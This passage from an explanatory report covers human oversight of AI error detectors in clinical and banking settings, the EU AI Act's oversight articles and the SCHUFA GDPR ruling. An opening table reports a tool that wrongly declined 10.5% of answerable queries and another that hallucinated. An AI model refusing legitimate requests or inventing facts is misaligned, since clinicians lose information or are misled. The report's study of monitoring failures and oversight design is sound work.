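| Tests | 333 | 80 |
| Major hallucinations | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Wrongly declined to answer | 35 (10.5%) | 0 |

A limit on hallucinations alone would not account for the information clinicians miss when SmartGuideline refuses to answer. Participants argued that missing information can do as much harm as false information, especially if the clinician doesn't know it is missing. Clinicians can see when SmartGuideline refuses and look up the guideline themselves, but a summary that leaves out an allergy doesn't show that anything is missing.

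The group also discussed answers that are accurate but come from the model's general knowledge instead of the approved sources. A detector that checks facts would pass these answers, while one that compares them with the approved sources would flag them. Before measuring precision, a hospital has to decide whether to count such flags as false alarms.

### Is the "clinician in the loop" a flawed remedy?

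Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that making clinicians approve AI outputs shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who can't be relied on to catch every error. In the article's example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and the doctor may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancerous.

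An error detector can create the same imbalance. If a hospital requires a written reason for dismissing a flag but not for accepting one, doctors have an incentive to accept false alarms. They have little incentive to check unflagged outputs, because checking takes time and usually finds no errors.

Other critics doubt that real review takes place. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarizes an article in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to cursory approval. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model rarely makes errors.

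*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that on some complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to them. A reviewer might therefore do harm by overruling correct verdicts. But the studies showing this isolate one part of clinical work, and a doctor who has examined the patient may know something that neither the primary model nor the detector does.

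Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen give the best reply. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they agree that a clinician's involvement is not enough and name four conditions that would make it effective. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, the authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. The hospital has to provide these conditions instead of relying on clinicians' own vigilance.

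*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a clinician who can't inspect the training data or detect drift shouldn't carry all the responsibility. Under its proposal, developers would be responsible for documenting limitations and validating updates, and healthcare organizations for local evaluation and monitoring. It also cites a survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. This is a reason to keep a doctor involved, but it doesn't show that the doctor will catch errors.

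The reply answers the criticism only where hospitals meet the conditions, and time is the hardest to provide. A detector can save reviewers time by pointing to likely errors, but it is also a second system whose limits they have to learn. If the hospital uses the saved time to give each doctor more cases, that time is no longer available for oversight. Nobody seems to have tested whether hospitals that meet all four conditions catch more AI errors than those that don't.

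The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price that accepts more of the criticism. For now, hospitals and regulators would give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and support. In the long term, regulators would evaluate medical AI as a tool that can work without constant clinician oversight. For an error detector, this would mean proving that it works as a safeguard, including on cases the primary model gets wrong.

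### Which detectors Article 14 covers

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with human oversight in Article 14. The article applies only to high-risk AI systems. These are mainly AI systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside assessment, and systems for a list of sensitive uses, such as scoring people's creditworthiness. The Act doesn't mention error detectors, but its categories suggest how it would treat those in the earlier cases:

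| Detector | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A monitor for an AI that reads brain scans | Probably, as medical device software |
| A checker of clinical summaries | Perhaps, if it counts as a medical device |
| A citation checker in a law firm | Probably not, since the list covers AI for judicial authorities |
| A checker of figures in company reports | Probably not, since the list covers credit scores for people |

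A detector can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, this depends on the supplier's intended purpose. Software counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it is meant solely for efficiency or convenience. A supplier might therefore avoid this classification by selling a detector to save reading time instead of to prevent missed diagnoses. This would be perverse, because a detector that saves reading time is more likely to end up as a safeguard. The supplier could not avoid high-risk status this way if the detector were itself a medical device that needed outside assessment.

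### Article 14, clause by clause

The first three paragraphs of Article 14 require suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. The supplier builds in some measures and leaves others to the user. A detector could be one of these measures for a high-risk primary model, but not the overseer, because the article reserves that role for "natural persons". If the detector is itself high-risk, people have to oversee it too.

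The fourth paragraph lists in five clauses what the system must enable those people to do. Under clause (a), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions. To do this for an error detector, they would need to know its sensitivity for each kind of error, its precision at the local base rate, and what it doesn't check.

Clause (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. This is a modest requirement, since people can know about the bias and still be subject to it. In the trial with medical students, a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no measurable difference. Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the output would be a stronger measure,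 but the clause doesn't require it.

Under clause (c), overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly. With a detector, they also have to interpret the absence of a flag, which means only that the tests that ran found no error. The material checked may still contain errors that those tests missed. The screen should make this clear and show which tests ran.

Clause (d) gives the overseers the power to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A doctor can disregard a flag by leaving the summary unchanged. To disregard the absence of a flag, the doctor has to check the summary anyway, and can do so only if it is still available and there is time to read it. If the detector releases unflagged summaries automatically, nobody can use this power before their release.

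Clause (e) requires a way to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". When someone stops a detector that serves as a safeguard, the outputs waiting to be checked should go to a person. Releasing them unchecked would create the danger the detector was there to prevent.

The fifth paragraph is stricter but covers only systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical characteristics. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, and a detector wouldn't count as one of the two.

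Article 26 sets out most of the duties of an organization that uses a high-risk system. The organization must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. If the organization has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

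*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies the oversight rules to software that reads prostate MRI scans and sends uncertain cases to manual review. Users can override the software. If the image is poor or the result doesn't match the scan, they should refer the case to a radiologist and record the reason. The hospital has to monitor the software more strictly because it works semi-autonomously. Like the Hong Kong bank's referral of "not sure" cases to experts, this arrangement is less effective against mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

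### When the duties take effect

None of the high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

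Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a medical detector before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Suppliers often update language models, so a detector based on one might lose its exemption sooner, but only if an update counts as a significant change.

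A softer duty already applies to organizations that supply or use AI, which must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The 2024 version of the Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. A hospital could use literacy training to explain to staff what its detector misses.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a part of the annex where very few of the Act's provisions would apply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The July amendment moved only machinery. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports that member governments insisted on keeping the AI rules for devices alongside the existing device rules, and it now hopes to change this through the reform of the device rules.

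On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for medical AI. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent testing, but the concern about oversight has some basis because the current device rules contain no specific human oversight duty that could replace Article 14 of the AI Act.

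### The SCHUFA judgment

European data-protection law already applies, so it may affect a detector sooner. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization might try to avoid this rule by describing its program's result as advice and having an employee approve it.

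The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar division of labor in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

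The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank would probably not have the information to give one.

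The ruling does not ban such scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for health data.

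The reasoning might extend to a detector that an organization calls advisory but always follows. Suppose a bank's primary model recommends approving a loan, a detector from another company flags the recommendation as unsupported, and the bank's staff refuse every flagged application. The applicant could argue, although this is not settled law, that the flag is the real decision because the staff draw strongly on it and the refusal has a serious effect.

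A supplier could give at least two answers. The first is that SCHUFA predicted a person's behavior, whereas the detector judges another program's output. This answer seems weaker, since Article 22 covers automated processing in general and the applicant loses the loan either way. The second is that a person makes the decision if a flag leads to a thorough review by someone who often reaches a different conclusion. This answer is strong if such reviews actually take place.

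The argument may be simpler for unflagged outputs. Software has made the whole decision if the primary model recommends refusing a loan, the detector raises no flag, and the bank refuses without anyone reading the file. Human review of the flagged cases would not take that decision outside Article 22.

How often staff follow the detector helps show whether they are reviewing its flags, but it needs to be compared with the detector's precision. If 85% of flags are correct, careful reviewers should reject about 15 of every 100, and staff who reject none are probably not reviewing the flags. If 99% are correct, rejecting none would prove very little. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal human checkpoint can satisfy a procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

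The argument does not apply to every detector. Article 22 protects people from decisions about them, so it would rarely matter for a detector that checks company accounts or legal citations.

### What oversight researchers recommend

Gaube and colleagues give the most detailed advice, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They divide oversight into three layers. In their example about head scans, the reporting radiologist corrects individual outputs as they arrive, senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns over weeks or months, and regulators and compliance officers enforce the rules. The team also applied the framework on paper to hiring, air traffic control and insulin delivery, but did not measure whether it reduced harm.

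Their advice and that of other researchers supports six practices for users of an error detector:

| Practice | Source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* | Strong evidence that accuracy changes between settings |
| A written rule for flagged and unflagged outputs | Gaube and colleagues on decision rules in general | Expert opinion |
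| Sampling of unflagged outputs | Gaube and colleagues on audits in general | Strong as a way to count misses, untested as a way to reduce harm |
| Logging of overrides | Gaube and colleagues | Expert opinion |
| A named person with authority and time | Duke Health and several others | Wide agreement and some indirect experimental support |
| A trigger for withdrawing the detector | Gaube and colleagues on the power to suspend AI | Expert opinion |

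Local validation (testing the detector on the organization's own outputs) has the best support because several detectors did much worse on new data or with a new primary model. The American bank guidance SR 26-2 also calls for banks to validate models.

The written rule should specify who acts on a flag, what that person checks, and how much of an unflagged output someone still has to read. Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles in the hiring example and found that two overseers might each leave the job to the other. A doctor who sees a flag and a safety officer who sees it on a dashboard could easily do the same.

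Gaube and colleagues suggest weekly or monthly reviews that look for patterns of missed findings, among other things. As in the bank example, these reviews can count a detector's misses only if they include a random sample of unflagged outputs, because a miss is by definition unflagged.

Logs of overrides are cheaper, and a cluster of overrides can show, for example, that the detector has started to raise false alarms on a new type of scan. But logging can also discourage overrides if only they require an explanation, as in the thyroid example. A hospital could avoid this by asking doctors for an equally brief reason for accepting or dismissing a flag.

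Almost everyone who writes about oversight wants a responsible person with enough authority and time. *Beyond Automation* also recommends training and a way to escalate problems, and *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* recommends that clinicians be able to suspend or reverse a decision. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the publications mostly offer arguments rather than experiments and partly rely on the same earlier work. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

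An organization can at least calculate how much time the review takes. If a detector raises 40 flags a day that need three minutes each, and the reviewer also reads 20 unflagged summaries for five minutes each, the work takes three hours and 40 minutes. A doctor with a full clinic doesn't have the time needed to follow the rule.

In the head-scan example, senior staff can restrict or suspend the AI system. They are more likely to use that power if they have agreed on a trigger beforehand. Suppose a hospital plants 50 known errors a month and expects its detector to catch 90% of them. It could withdraw the detector after any month with ten or more misses. A detector that still had 90% sensitivity would miss that many by chance in about one month in 40. If sensitivity had fallen to 70%, the hospital would have a 96% chance of catching the problem in the first month. If it had fallen only to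 80%, the chance would be 56%, so the hospital should also add up the results over several months.

Withdrawing a detector also requires people who can do the work without it. Air traffic control has basic backup systems that let aircraft land safely when the main ones fail. A hospital that has cut its reviewers' hours because of a detector has no such backup. Gaube and colleagues also warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. Clinicians could keep that expertise by regularly checking some summaries with the detector off.
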